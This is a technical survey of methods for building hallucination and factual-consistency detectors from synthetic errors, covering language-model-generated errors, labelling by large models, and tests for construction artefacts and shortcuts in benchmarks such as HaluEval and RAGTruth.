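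Balanced training data also distorts the detector's probabilities. Suppose its scores are accurate when half the reviews contain errors, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 of an error. To adjust for the real reviews, a user multiplies these odds by 20/1,141, the ratio of reviews with errors to clean ones. The result is about 0.16 to 1, or a probability of 14%. An alarm would be more likely right than wrong only if the original score exceeded about 0.983.

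Raising the threshold this way requires only an estimate of how common errors are, not retraining. But it does not change how the detector ranks the reviews, so it helps only if reviews with genuine errors score higher than the clean reviews that cause false alarms.

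## 2020 to 2026: errors written by language models

Rule-based edits such as FactCC's produced errors that differed from those of real summarizers, and some of the edited sentences had the wrong label. Since 2020, researchers have increasingly used language models as the source of errors. The resulting text is more fluent and the errors are more varied, but they still need labels. Four methods are common:

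| Method | Where the error comes from | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Infilling | a model fills gaps in a correct text | a program compares the new text with the old one |
| Labelled outputs | a system makes mistakes in its ordinary work | a larger model judges the output |
| Instructed errors | a model follows an instruction to write something unsupported | the instruction, often with a check by a model |
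| Induced errors | a model answers without the information it needs | another model marks the mistakes |

### Filling gaps in a correct text

Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, trained detectors that mark the hallucinated words in translations and summaries. They made their training data by altering reference translations and summaries with BART, which had learned during pretraining to restore damaged text:

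1. A program hides a random share of the words in a reference text T and replaces some others with random words. For translations, it hides up to 60% and replaces up to 30%. For summaries, the limits are 40% and 20%.
2. BART rebuilds a complete sentence, T′. It does not receive the source, so it fills the gaps with whatever suits the remaining words.
3. The program finds the smallest set of word changes that turns T′ back into T. It labels the words of T′ that it has to delete or replace as hallucinated, and all the others as supported.

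Suppose that the museum sentence is the reference translation of a Chinese source, and that BART produces the following (invented) version:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | The museum reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation. |
| With gaps | The museum reopened on [gap] after a [gap] [gap]. |
| Rebuilt | The museum reopened on Saturday after a major refurbishment. |

The program labels "Saturday", "major" and "refurbishment" as hallucinated. The first two labels are right, but the third is wrong because a refurbishment is a renovation. Omissions get no label, as with dependency arcs.

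This method needs no grammar rules or lists of names, and BART's replacements usually fit the sentence better than random swaps. But BART doesn't receive the source and generates replacements from context, so its errors resemble invented details more than misreadings of the source, such as two events merged into one.

### Keeping the detector from comparing the two versions

During training, the detector reads the source S, the reference T and the altered text T′ together, and predicts a label for every word of T′. The detector could find the changed words by comparing T′ with T and ignoring S, but this shortcut would be useless in practice, where there is no reference.

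Zhou and colleagues took two measures against it. They randomly removed 30% of the words from the reference for translations and 50% for summaries, so the detector had to rely on the source for the missing information. For translations, they also altered a paraphrase instead of the reference. A translation model translated the source to produce D, BART altered D to produce D′, and the labels came from comparing D′ with D. The detector received the source S, the reference T and D′. Because T and D already differ in wording, comparing T with D′ no longer reveals the labels.

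The paraphrase step raised the F1 for hallucinated words from 63.7 to 65.8 on one translation system's output. The same idea failed for summaries, where F1 fell from 61.7 to 38.2 when the researchers used a summarization model's outputs as the starting texts. These outputs already contained hallucinations, which the program labelled as supported wherever BART left them unchanged. Starting from sentences copied out of the article gave an F1 of 43.6, probably because they differed too much from the reworded summaries in the test.

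Removing the reference from training altogether also made the summary detector much worse. Seeing part of the reference during training evidently helped the detector, even though it later had to work without one.

### Results on labelled translations and summaries

For the translation test, three bilingual annotators marked hallucinated words in two systems' translations of 250 Chinese sentences from patents and texts about COVID-19. For the summary test, Zhou and colleagues used the spans that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked in the output of four XSum systems. The table gives the F1 for hallucinated words. The last column is calculated from the share of words that annotators marked.

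| Output tested | Trained detector | Best simple rule | Flagging every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, standard Transformer | 65.8 | 29.5 | 30.7 |
| Translations, mBART | 41.9 | 9.9 | 20.0 |
| Summaries, PtGen | 63.7 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Summaries, TConvS2S | 65.9 | 63.7 | 69.2 |
| Summaries, TranS2S | 61.7 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| Summaries, BERTS2S | 55.5 | 55.1 | 54.6 |

The simple rules flag words that have no counterpart in the source. For most of the summaries, the best rule flagged a word if neither it nor a WordNet synonym appeared in the article. The trained detector beat these rules in every comparison, by a wide margin on translations and a narrow one on summaries.

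On summaries, however, Zhou and colleagues' method did no better by F1 than flagging every word, because annotators marked 38% to 53% of all words. Balanced accuracy is a clearer measure here. The published figures imply about 80% and 66% for the two translation systems, but only 61% to 63% for the summaries. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the summary detector did worse because its input limit cut off the end of long articles. Unsupported content in XSum's reference summaries may also have made some training labels wrong, as in Goyal and Durrett's 2021 experiment.

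A further experiment compared synthetic labels with human ones. In a shared task on finding wrong words in English-German translations, the same kind of network reached an F1 of 37.1 for wrong words after training on BART's errors, and 50.8 after training on 13,442 translations that people had corrected. The lower score was still above the 36.0 of the third-placed entry in the original competition, which had used human labels.

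The detector was accurate enough to improve a translation model. Zhou and colleagues trained the model on its own translations, and its BLEU score rose from 19.3 to 20.3 out of 100 when they ignored the words that the detector flagged.

### Choosing what to replace

BART's output can stray from the source's topic. *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) keeps the errors relevant by giving the model both the article and the reference summary, with key information hidden. The model has enough context to stay on topic, but not enough information to get the details right. On seven benchmarks, detectors trained on these summaries generally did better than existing ones.

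In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to replace phrases in human-written summaries. A program identifies the phrases in the article and summary that state who did what to whom, then hides some of those in the summary. The model fills the gaps either with phrases from elsewhere in the article, which imitates intrinsic errors, or with new content, which imitates extrinsic ones. A detector trained on this data and ordinary entailment data improved on the best earlier results on four summarization benchmarks.

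Both methods give more control over the mix of errors, but they still rely on the assumption that the new text is wrong. In one example, Utama and colleagues' model changed "sinkhole" to "water" in a summary that said a sinkhole had nearly swallowed a Los Angeles fire engine. The article describes the sinkhole as waterlogged, so the altered summary is arguably still correct.

### Real summaries with labels from a large model

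In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) collected mistakes made by summarization models instead of altering correct text. They fine-tuned five T5 models of different sizes on XSum and used them to summarize articles from CNN/DailyMail. FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary by whether the article supported it, producing about 1.4 million labelled examples.

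Using summarizers of different sizes produced a range of errors. FLAN-PaLM judged 14% of the largest summarizer's outputs to be unsupported, compared with 68% of the smallest one's. The process needs no reference summaries, and researchers can repeat it with newer summarizers as errors change.

However, the labelling model's mistakes become part of the training data. When experts checked 100 of FLAN-PaLM's labels, they disagreed with one of the 50 "unsupported" labels and ten of the 50 "supported" ones. Most of the mistakes they found were therefore missed errors, and a detector trained on these labels may learn to miss the same kinds of error. Filtering out doubtful labels made the data more accurate but did not improve the detector.

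Even so, the trained detector did better than FLAN-PaLM, the model that had labelled its data. T5-11B, fine-tuned on the entailment dataset ANLI and the full synthetic set, reached an average AUROC of 0.878 on the five summarization datasets in *TRUE*. FLAN-PaLM scored 0.849, and the same T5 model trained only on ANLI scored 0.827. Gekhman and colleagues think T5 beat FLAN-PaLM partly because it specialised in one task and one kind of text. T5 had also learned from ANLI's human labels.

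### Comparison with altered summaries

Gekhman and colleagues also compared their data with earlier synthetic sets under equal conditions. They took 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles, and combined them with ANLI to train T5-11B. They tested on human-labelled summaries written by real systems and measured performance by AUROC.

| Training data | CNN/DailyMail tests | XSum tests |
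|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 0.811 | 0.850 |
| ANLI and FactCC's rule-based edits | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| ANLI and replaced phrases from Utama and colleagues | 0.878 | 0.754 |
| ANLI and labelled outputs from Gekhman and colleagues | 0.879 | 0.860 |

On summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, a detector trained on summaries in which a language model had replaced phrases did as well as one trained on labelled real outputs, and clearly better than one trained on rule-based edits. On XSum, training on the replaced phrases lowered the score by almost ten points, more than FactCC's edits did, so more fluent errors did not make the detector more robust to a change of news collection. Two other sets of altered summaries also lowered the XSum score, and only the labelled outputs raised it, by one point.

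The XSum comparison favours the labelled outputs in one respect. The summarizers that produced them were trained on XSum, so the outputs probably resembled XSum summaries even though the articles came from CNN/DailyMail. The altered summaries were made from CNN/DailyMail references, which stay closer to the article. The XSum tests therefore differed from the labelled outputs in their articles, but much less in summary style.

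A second experiment measured the effects of better labels and more natural summaries separately. The researchers had FLAN-PaLM relabel the altered summaries from Utama and colleagues. They also randomly flipped labels on their own summarizers' outputs until those labels were about as inaccurate as the original labels on the altered summaries.

| Summaries | Labels | Average AUROC on *TRUE* |
|---|---|---|
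| Altered references | from the alteration | 0.808 |
| Altered references | from FLAN-PaLM | 0.853 |
| Real outputs | from FLAN-PaLM, with random mistakes added | 0.855 |
| Real outputs | from FLAN-PaLM | 0.864 |

Relabelling alone accounted for 4.5 of the 5.6 points gained by switching to the new data, so wrong labels, rather than unnatural errors, caused much of the altered summaries' weakness. Using real outputs with inaccurate labels helped about as much as relabelling, but random labelling mistakes are probably less harmful than the systematic ones that alterations cause. If an alteration often produces a harmless rewording, the detector can learn to flag that kind of rewording as an error.

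The method also works in languages that lack the grammar tools needed for careful alterations. Adding labelled summaries in English, French, Spanish and German improved a multilingual detector in 35 of the 45 languages tested.

### Telling a model to write an error

Researchers have more control over the errors in their training data if they ask a language model to write a wrong version of a correct response than if they wait for summarizers to make mistakes. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite each system response twice, once faithfully and once with a hallucination. Because both versions are rewrites, the detector is less able to tell them apart by the writing model's style. A small T5 model trained on this data was faster and more accurate than the best detectors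 without task-specific training.

Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, kept the good responses as they were and matched the style of the bad ones to them. Their method has four steps:

1. People describe the kinds of error they want to detect and give one example of each. The experiments used inconsistent names, irrelevant content and nonsensical responses.
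2. A language model reads the good responses in batches and lists features of their style, such as length and tone. It then merges the lists repeatedly until only a few guidelines remain.
3. A model writes three candidates for each kind of error, following both the description and the style guidelines.
4. A model scores the candidates from 1 to 10, with higher scores for responses that are more hallucinated and more plausible. The program keeps the best one.

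The researchers applied this to three collections of conversations, using six language models as writers. Detectors trained and tested on the same writer's errors had an average F1 of 0.938, while the language models scored 0.613 when prompted to find the errors. The difference is hard to interpret because each dataset had three hallucinated responses for every good one. If the test data kept that ratio, flagging every response as hallucinated would give an F1 of about 0.86.

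Describing the errors mattered more than matching the style. On test errors written with both kinds of guidance, leaving the style guidelines out of the training data lowered the average F1 by about one point, while leaving out the error descriptions lowered it by about eight. Detectors can do worse on types of error that the descriptions omit. When Xie and colleagues removed inconsistent names from the training data for one collection, the F1 for such errors fell from 0.858 to 0.451. All of these tests used errors that models had written on request, so they do not show how well the detectors would find natural ones.

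### HAD: eleven types of error

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended instructed errors to many tasks, including summarization, dialogue, turning data into text, story writing and mathematics. It defined 11 types of hallucination. Seven are failures to follow the instructions, match the source or stay internally consistent, and they include contradicting the source, adding baseless information and omitting required details. The other four are factual errors about the world, such as inventing an entity or attributing a made-up claim to a real one.

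Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct output, the definition of one type of error and three examples, and had it write a version with that error. GPT-4o then checked the candidates against a list of criteria, and 82.3% passed, leaving 90,088 examples. Xu and colleagues added correct outputs, drew a training set of about 90,000 examples and fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each output, the main detectors name the type of error, mark the wrong words and write a correction.

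GPT-4o's check was probably too lenient. When two people reviewed 1,240 candidates for the test set, they accepted only 66.4% and edited others to meet the criteria. Some of the rejected examples may still have contained an error, but of the wrong type. Removing GPT-4o's check lowered the detector's F1 for naming the type of error, averaged over all types, only from 76.3 to 75.7.

The table separates tests on injected errors from tests on real model outputs. HaluEval contains both kinds, and FaithBench consists of summaries by modern language models. Scores are balanced accuracies for FaithBench and accuracies for the other tests. "HAD-14B, binary" is a version that only decides whether an output contains an error.

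| Test | Errors | HAD-14B | HAD-14B, binary | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAD's own test set | injected | 89.1% | 87.8% | 63.1% | 58.5% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | injected | 82.3% | 82.2% | 73.6% | 77.9% |
| HaluEval, questions | injected | 86.7% | 92.4% | 86.3% | 50.7% |
| HaluEval, summaries | injected | 81.4% | 84.6% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| HaluEval, general requests | natural | 79.9% | 76.6% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
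| FaithBench | natural | 51.9% | 57.7% | 56.3% | 52.9% |

The better of the two trained versions beat both general models every time on injected errors, usually by a wide margin. This advantage largely disappeared on natural errors. Both general models did slightly better on HaluEval's general requests. On FaithBench, no model did much better than guessing, and the binary version's 1.4-point lead over GPT-4o is too small to mean much.

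The detector also could not make up for missing knowledge. On its own test set, its F1 was only 35.9 for wrongly recalled facts and 26.9 for wrong inferences from facts, mostly because it accepted the false statements. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised F1 to 52.2 for wrong inferences but only to 37.8 for wrongly recalled facts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors do not cover the full variety of natural ones, and that their detectors can mark only one wrong passage per output.

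### Withholding the information

PsiloQA, the semi-natural dataset introduced in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, uses factual questions to bring out models' own mistakes:

1. GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes questions with correct answers.
2. Another language model answers each question without the passage.
3. GPT-4o compares this answer with the passage and the correct answer, and marks the words that are wrong.
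4. Filters remove faulty markings, incomplete or subjective questions, and refusals to answer.

In one example, the passage gives 1987 as the year Japan Airlines became fully private. A model answers 1989 from memory, and GPT-4o marks only the year. The finished training set has 63,792 examples in 14 languages, with answers from 24 models.

No one tells the answering model to be wrong, so its errors reflect what it misremembers and how it normally writes. But it answers without a source, so the data contains few of the errors a model can make when it summarizes an article or answers from retrieved passages, such as misreading the text or wrongly combining passages. GPT-4o's own mistakes can enter the data in two ways, because it both writes the correct answers and marks the errors.

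Three annotators marked 100 English examples to check GPT-4o's labels. The researchers measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters both sides marked divided by the number at least one side marked. If one annotator marks "1989" and another marks "in 1989", the IoU is 4/7, or 57%. Two annotators had an average IoU of 76.8%. GPT-4o reached 71.0% when compared with the characters marked by any of the three, so its labels were close to human quality on this sample.

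### How well the induced errors transfer

The researchers fine-tuned mmBERT, a multilingual encoder with 307 million parameters, on the English part of PsiloQA, on the human-labelled question-answering part of RAGTruth, or on both. They then tested the detectors on Mu-SHROOM and HalluEntity, which contain natural errors, and on FAVA-Bench, which contains inserted ones. The scores are intersection over union (IoU).

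| Training data | Mu-SHROOM (English) | HalluEntity | FAVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RAGTruth*, question answering | 40.3% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| PsiloQA, English | 58.5% | 30.8% | 14.3% |
| Both | 55.9% | 25.5% | 14.9% |

Training on PsiloQA brought a large gain on Mu-SHROOM, a small one on HalluEntity and none on FAVA-Bench. But average precision, which does not depend on a threshold, rose on all three, from 46.5% to 70.2% on Mu-SHROOM, from 40.9% to 56.3% on HalluEntity and from 18.6% to 23.1% on FAVA-Bench.

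Two differences between the datasets limit what this comparison shows about human and automatic labels. The English part of PsiloQA has nearly 23,000 examples, while the question-answering part of *RAGTruth* has 5,034. PsiloQA also uses the same answering models as Mu-SHROOM, so the detector trained on it had learned from errors by the same models that produced the Mu-SHROOM test answers. This helps when the models to be checked are known in advance, but it makes the gain on Mu-SHROOM a poor estimate of the gain on other models.

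On PsiloQA's own test, a single detector trained on all 14 languages had a higher IoU than detectors trained on each language separately in 13 of them. For Arabic, IoU rose from 45.7% to 58.1%. Only English, which had by far the most examples, had a lower IoU, by 1.4 points.

### Does more varied data help?

A language model asked for thousands of errors may keep producing similar ones. Xie and colleagues tried to avoid this by combining errors from several models without changing the size of the dataset. On errors by models that had not contributed to the training data, the average F1 rose from 0.846 to 0.878, and the results varied less from one model to another. On errors by models that had contributed, it fell from 0.938 to 0.912. Mixing models is therefore better only if the source of the errors is unknown.

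Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, measured variety directly. They induced errors by changing a model's internal vectors while it was writing. In the simplest version, they averaged the difference between the vectors for unfaithful and faithful examples over 128 pairs. They then added this average, v, to the model's vector h at each step:

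h ← h + λv.

A larger λ steers the model more strongly towards unfaithful answers. The researchers replaced the unfaithful answers in a *RAGTruth* training set with steered ones, kept the faithful answers and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter detector. They trained another detector on errors that the model had written on request, then tested both on the same real *RAGTruth* answers. Training on steered errors gave a higher AUROC than training on requested ones in 19 of 28 runs, and one of the better settings reached a modest 0.697.

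Stronger steering produced more errors but less fluent and less varied text. Deshpande and colleagues therefore proposed choosing λ by the harmonic mean of three scores: how unfaithful, how fluent and how varied the answers are. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low. They tested how closely this and other measures followed the detector's AUROC across the 28 runs:

| Measure of the synthetic answers | Correlation with AUROC |
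|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | −0.57 |
| Fluency | +0.60 |
| Unfaithfulness and fluency | −0.05 |
| Unfaithfulness, fluency and variety | +0.10 to +0.27 |

The range in the last row comes from three ways of measuring variety. Adding variety improved the combined score, but even the highest of these correlations could easily arise by chance in 28 runs. Fluency alone was a much better guide, and the data with the most blatant errors tended to produce the worst detectors. In another 24 runs that changed only one layer of the model, the three-part score had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65. That score includes fluency, so the result does not show how much variety contributed. For hallucinations, the evidence against forcing errors too hard is therefore stronger than the evidence that variety matters, which is suggestive.

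### Trained detectors and general models as judges

Small detectors compete with general models prompted to act as judges. In 2024, *MiniCheck* nearly matched GPT-4. The *HAD* results suggest that small detectors also come close to general models on natural errors, but the models used for comparison, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024. On the real peer reviews in *HalluPeer*, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 was far more precise than a detector fine-tuned on synthetic errors, though it found slightly fewer of the hallucinations.

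Qiu and colleagues tested 14 general models on their benchmark of injected errors, counting an answer of "uncertain" as half right. On English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 84.9% accurate, GPT-5.4 71.3% and the small Qwen3-8B 53.8%. The models had to judge these texts without a source, so the task tested their knowledge of the world. On English records of AI agents at work, where the task was to find steps that did not follow from the instructions or tool results, GPT-5.4 was the most accurate at 72.4%, and Qwen3-8B was much closer to the top at 66.6%. A small model is therefore at less of a disadvantage when it is given the evidence, as a detector is when it checks an output against a source.

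They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 5,000 pairs from the benchmark. Both models improved at finding, locating and correcting errors in the benchmark's test set. On other datasets, the models improved on Chinese texts but got worse on English texts and agent records. Like the benchmark, the English texts contained errors that a language model had written on request, so the training did not carry over reliably even between sets of instructed errors. The fine-tuned detectors were not dependable outside the benchmark even though three models from different families had written its errors and the researchers had kept only examples that all three rated highly.

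## 2018 to 2026: does the detector read the source or the traces of editing?

Detectors trained on synthetic errors usually do well on more errors of the same kind, but some of that success may not depend on the source. If a program made every unsupported output by adding "not", a detector could score perfectly by looking for that word. A clue left by the way researchers made the data is called a construction artefact. Entailment researchers found many such clues in 2018, and their tests also work for hallucination detectors.

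### Guessing the label from the output alone

The simplest test is to train a classifier without showing it the source. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a basic text classifier on only the outputs of entailment pairs. It was 67.0% accurate on SNLI, the caption-based pairs of Bowman and colleagues, compared with a baseline of 34.3% from always choosing the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against a baseline of about 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network and beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten datasets.

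The clues came from the crowd workers' habits. When they had to write something definitely false, they often used "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For true sentences, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For sentences that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause. The example in the instructions, which included animals outdoors and puppies running to catch a stick, probably encouraged these habits. Length also helped predict the label, because half of the outputs with at least 12 words were neutral.

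Gururangan and colleagues then tested three entailment models that received both texts. The best was 93.4% accurate on the SNLI examples that the output-only classifier got right and 72.7% accurate on the rest. This suggests that the models used the clues, although examples without clues may also be harder for other reasons. Removing the easy examples does not reliably fix the problem. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue for the other two classes.

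One of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested resembles the synthetic data used for detectors. Its outputs are sentences with one word replaced, and the unsupported ones use words that crowd workers had rejected as paraphrases. For example, "That is the way the system works" became "That is the way the system creations". The output-only classifier scored 61.1%, against 57.5% for always guessing the most common label, and it seemed to rely on grammar. Among outputs that it classified correctly, 88% of 50 supported ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 unsupported ones.

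A classifier can score well without the source because it has learned something about the world, rather than because of an artefact. In another dataset, the classifier correctly accepted a statement that experts were sentient and rejected one that a campaign was sentient. FactCC's example of a football coach called Bordeaux is similar. But a detector that relies on statements being implausible will miss plausible errors.

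*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that output-only classifiers also do well on entailment data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data worked much better on other models' data than on SNLI, so the models' outputs probably share some of the clues that the classifiers use. Mixing several writers, as Xie and colleagues did, may therefore leave some of these clues in place.

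Length remains a common clue. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer has fewer than 28 words, so a detector could safely accept anything shorter. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that models' own wrong answers also tend to be longer, so length is not purely an artefact. A model may elaborate to keep an incorrect answer coherent.

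### What the data allows and what the detector does

An output-only classifier can measure the clues in a dataset, but not whether a detector that receives both texts uses those clues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose SNLI examples that a simple model could classify from the output alone or from word counts, then edited each source so that the correct label changed.

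In one pair, the source described a little girl with an ox in a green field, and the output described her riding it in a desert. The source was then edited to place them in the Sahara, so that it supported the output. An entailment model trained on ordinary SNLI data predicted the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes. It had learned to use the source despite the clues in its training data.

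However, it was right only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. In hallucination detection, such a change turns an unsupported output into a supported one. A detector with the same weakness would keep flagging an added detail even when the source contains it. The 42% figure comes from 50 examples, so its sampling error is about seven percentage points.

Rewriting sources by hand is slow. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) instead replaced each source with a random one from the same dataset. A model that had predicted entailment or contradiction for the original pair should then predict neutral. Models trained on MNLI changed their prediction in only 46.9% to 81.8% of cases. On RTE, a smaller entailment dataset with weaker clues, the figure was at least 97%.

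Strong clues did not always lead models to ignore the source. Some question-answering datasets had even stronger clues than MNLI, but models trained on them passed the test more than 95% of the time. Elazar and colleagues easily fixed the problem for MNLI by adding pairs with random sources to the training data, which raised one model's score on the test from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its ordinary accuracy at 89.3%. Random pairs may be too easy to teach a model fine distinctions, but they can train it not to ignore the source.

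A model trained on pairs has never received an output alone, so if the source is removed, an odd prediction may only reflect the unfamiliar input. Replacing the source keeps the paired format, but the replacement has to be unrelated. SNLI's captions are so alike that only 70% of 50 random pairs were neutral, and Elazar and colleagues left that dataset out.

### Five ways to corrupt a Sinhala translation

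*Fact over Fiction* combines these controls in one study of hallucination detection. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke took 7,500 Sinhala sentences with English translations and corrupted the English in five ways. The museum examples in the table are invented, and the F1 scores are for finding the changed words in test sentences.

| Corruption | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a name, place or date with another of the same type | reopened on Monday → reopened on Friday | 0.916 |
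| Replace a word with its antonym | the old museum → the new museum | 0.934 |
| Exchange subject and object | The manager contacted the client → The client contacted the manager | 0.804 |
| Change a whole number | 300 visitors → 340 visitors | 0.933 |
| Have a translation model rewrite the English with a high degree of randomness | The museum reopened → The gallery welcomed crowds | 0.828 |

The program kept a random rewrite only if its BERTScore similarity to the original was below 0.92, which removed about two thirds of the random rewrites. Of the corrupted sentences, 42.9% contain more than one corruption. The detector's dataset combined the 7,500 original translations with 7,500 corrupted ones. The researchers put each Sinhala source in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and fine-tuned a multilingual encoder to label each English word.

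To label the words, a program aligned each corrupted sentence with the original translation and marked replaced or inserted words as unsupported. Random rewrites often contain harmless spelling or grammatical variants, so the program compared their new words with nearby original ones by

similarity = 2M / (length of word 1 + length of word 2),

where M is the number of matching letters. A new word with a similarity of at least 0.80 counted as supported. "Colour" and "color" share five letters, which gives 10/11, or 0.91. "Stated" and "said" share three, which gives 6/10, so "stated" stayed unsupported although it means much the same.

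### With the right source, the wrong source and none

The researchers tested the finished detector with the correct Sinhala source, with a different source of similar length, and with no source. They also trained a separate detector that never received a source. All four tests used the original labels.

| Condition | F1 for unsupported words | AUROC for sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct source | 0.841 | 0.970 |
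| Shuffled source | 0.314 | 0.540 |
| Source removed | 0.295 | 0.507 |
| Detector trained without sources | 0.622 | 0.850 |

The detector trained without sources reached an AUROC of 0.850, which shows that the corrupted English contains strong clues, such as antonyms that don't fit and clumsy random rewrites. Access to the source raised AUROC to 0.970, removing about four fifths of the ranking errors.

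The shuffled sources show that the full detector uses the Sinhala text. It flagged 4.5% of correct translations when they were paired with their own source and 100% when they were paired with a wrong one, although the English had not changed. A detector that relied only on traces of editing would have flagged the same translations both times.

These findings are compatible. Any detector trained on this data can learn the clues in it, but the clues alone leave many errors undetected. A detector that also receives the source can therefore lower its training loss further by comparing the text with it, and may well learn to do this as well as use the clues.

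The controls do not measure how much the full detector still relies on the clues. With a wrong source, every output is unsupported, so the original labels no longer apply and even a perfect detector would have an AUROC near 0.5. With a wrong or missing source, the full detector also flagged nearly everything, which would hide any smaller effect of the clues. Its published scores imply that about 17% of the test words are labelled "unsupported". Flagging every word would then give an F1 of about 0.29, close to the detector's scores under those conditions.

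A more telling test, which the study did not include, would pair corrupted English with a Sinhala source that has the same meaning. If "the client contacted the manager" is a faithful translation of its new source, a detector that still rejects it is reacting to traces of editing. The study's wrong sources were also unrelated to the English, so a rough comparison of topics was enough to reject those pairs.

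### False alarms on correct rewordings

The full detector often flags correct synonyms, which the researchers trace to the word alignment. The training labels mark "stated" as unsupported where the original translation has "said", so the detector learned to treat some valid rewordings as errors. The spelling rule also accepts some different words as variants. In a sample of 20 words that it had accepted with a similarity between 0.80 and 0.90, only 11 were real variants.

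Sinhala grammar causes further false alarms. Colloquial Sinhala often omits the subject of a sentence, and a translation system has to supply one in English. The detector can flag the added subject because it has no counterpart in the source.

No one has measured how often such mistakes happen in practice. The researchers ran the detector on eight translation systems' output for 1,485 test sentences, and it flagged between 51 and 433 sentences per system. No one labelled these translations by hand, so it is unknown how many of the flagged sentences were wrong. The controls establish that the detector compares the texts, but not whether it finds natural errors.

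### Using the source only to look for copied text

Elazar and colleagues point out that a detector relying on word overlap would do almost perfectly on a source-swapping test, because a random source shares few words with the output. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) looked for this reliance on word overlap in FactCC and the 2021 version of DAE.

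The study used summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles by 16 systems and measured copying by density, the average length of the passages that a summary takes from its article. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.59 with density but only 0.36 with human ratings of faithfulness. For DAE, the figures were 0.76 and 0.38. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did.

Some correlation with copying is justified because copied text is usually supported. The researchers therefore also compared systems that humans rated highly faithful even though they copied little. The table shows how often each measure ranked two systems in the same order as the human raters.

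| Measure | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Detector trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Both detectors did worse than guessing within the second group. The systems in that group had similar human ratings, which makes them hard to rank, but scores this far below 50% suggest that the detectors ranked systems higher for copying more, even where copying was not a sign of faithfulness.

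Durmus and colleagues reduced the problem with adversarial training. They added a second output layer that predicts density from the encoder's vectors, then reversed its training signal when updating the encoder. The encoder learned vectors that are useful for judging faithfulness but poor for predicting density. Synonym pairs serve the same purpose by adding supported outputs with new wording.

### Shortcuts in hallucination benchmarks

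Benchmarks can contain the same kinds of clue. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detection methods on six collections, including HaluEval. They compared them with a simple measure of shared words called TxtEmb:

s = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer)).

Tfidf turns a text into a vector of word counts that gives rare words more weight. TxtEmb reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without access to a language model. However, it uses the reference answer, which a detector would not have in practice. If the reference serves as the correct example, its similarity to itself is 1 and any altered answer scores lower, so a high AUROC is almost guaranteed. The result shows that the two answers differ in wording, which is a weaker finding than showing that the hallucinated answer alone contains a clue.

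Hussain and Kantarcioglu's main concern is that the tested model received both the right and the hallucinated answer in its prompt. Testers can avoid this, because HaluEval stores the two answers separately, and *CHORD* (2026) describes a setup that hides the hallucinated one from the model. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had a model answer HaluEval's questions freely, their detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

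On *RAGTruth*, whose answers come from models performing ordinary tasks, most methods scored close to chance. The paper's text puts them all between 0.43 and 0.57, but its main table also lists scores of 0.39 and 0.78. On HaluBench, another collection of freely generated answers, the best probes reached 0.91 and TxtEmb 0.77, so the probes relied on more than shared words.

A test built from natural errors can still contain shortcuts. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found one that arises when researchers pool *RAGTruth*'s three tasks. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions of businesses from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712, which is within the range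 of three published methods (0.704 to 0.746).

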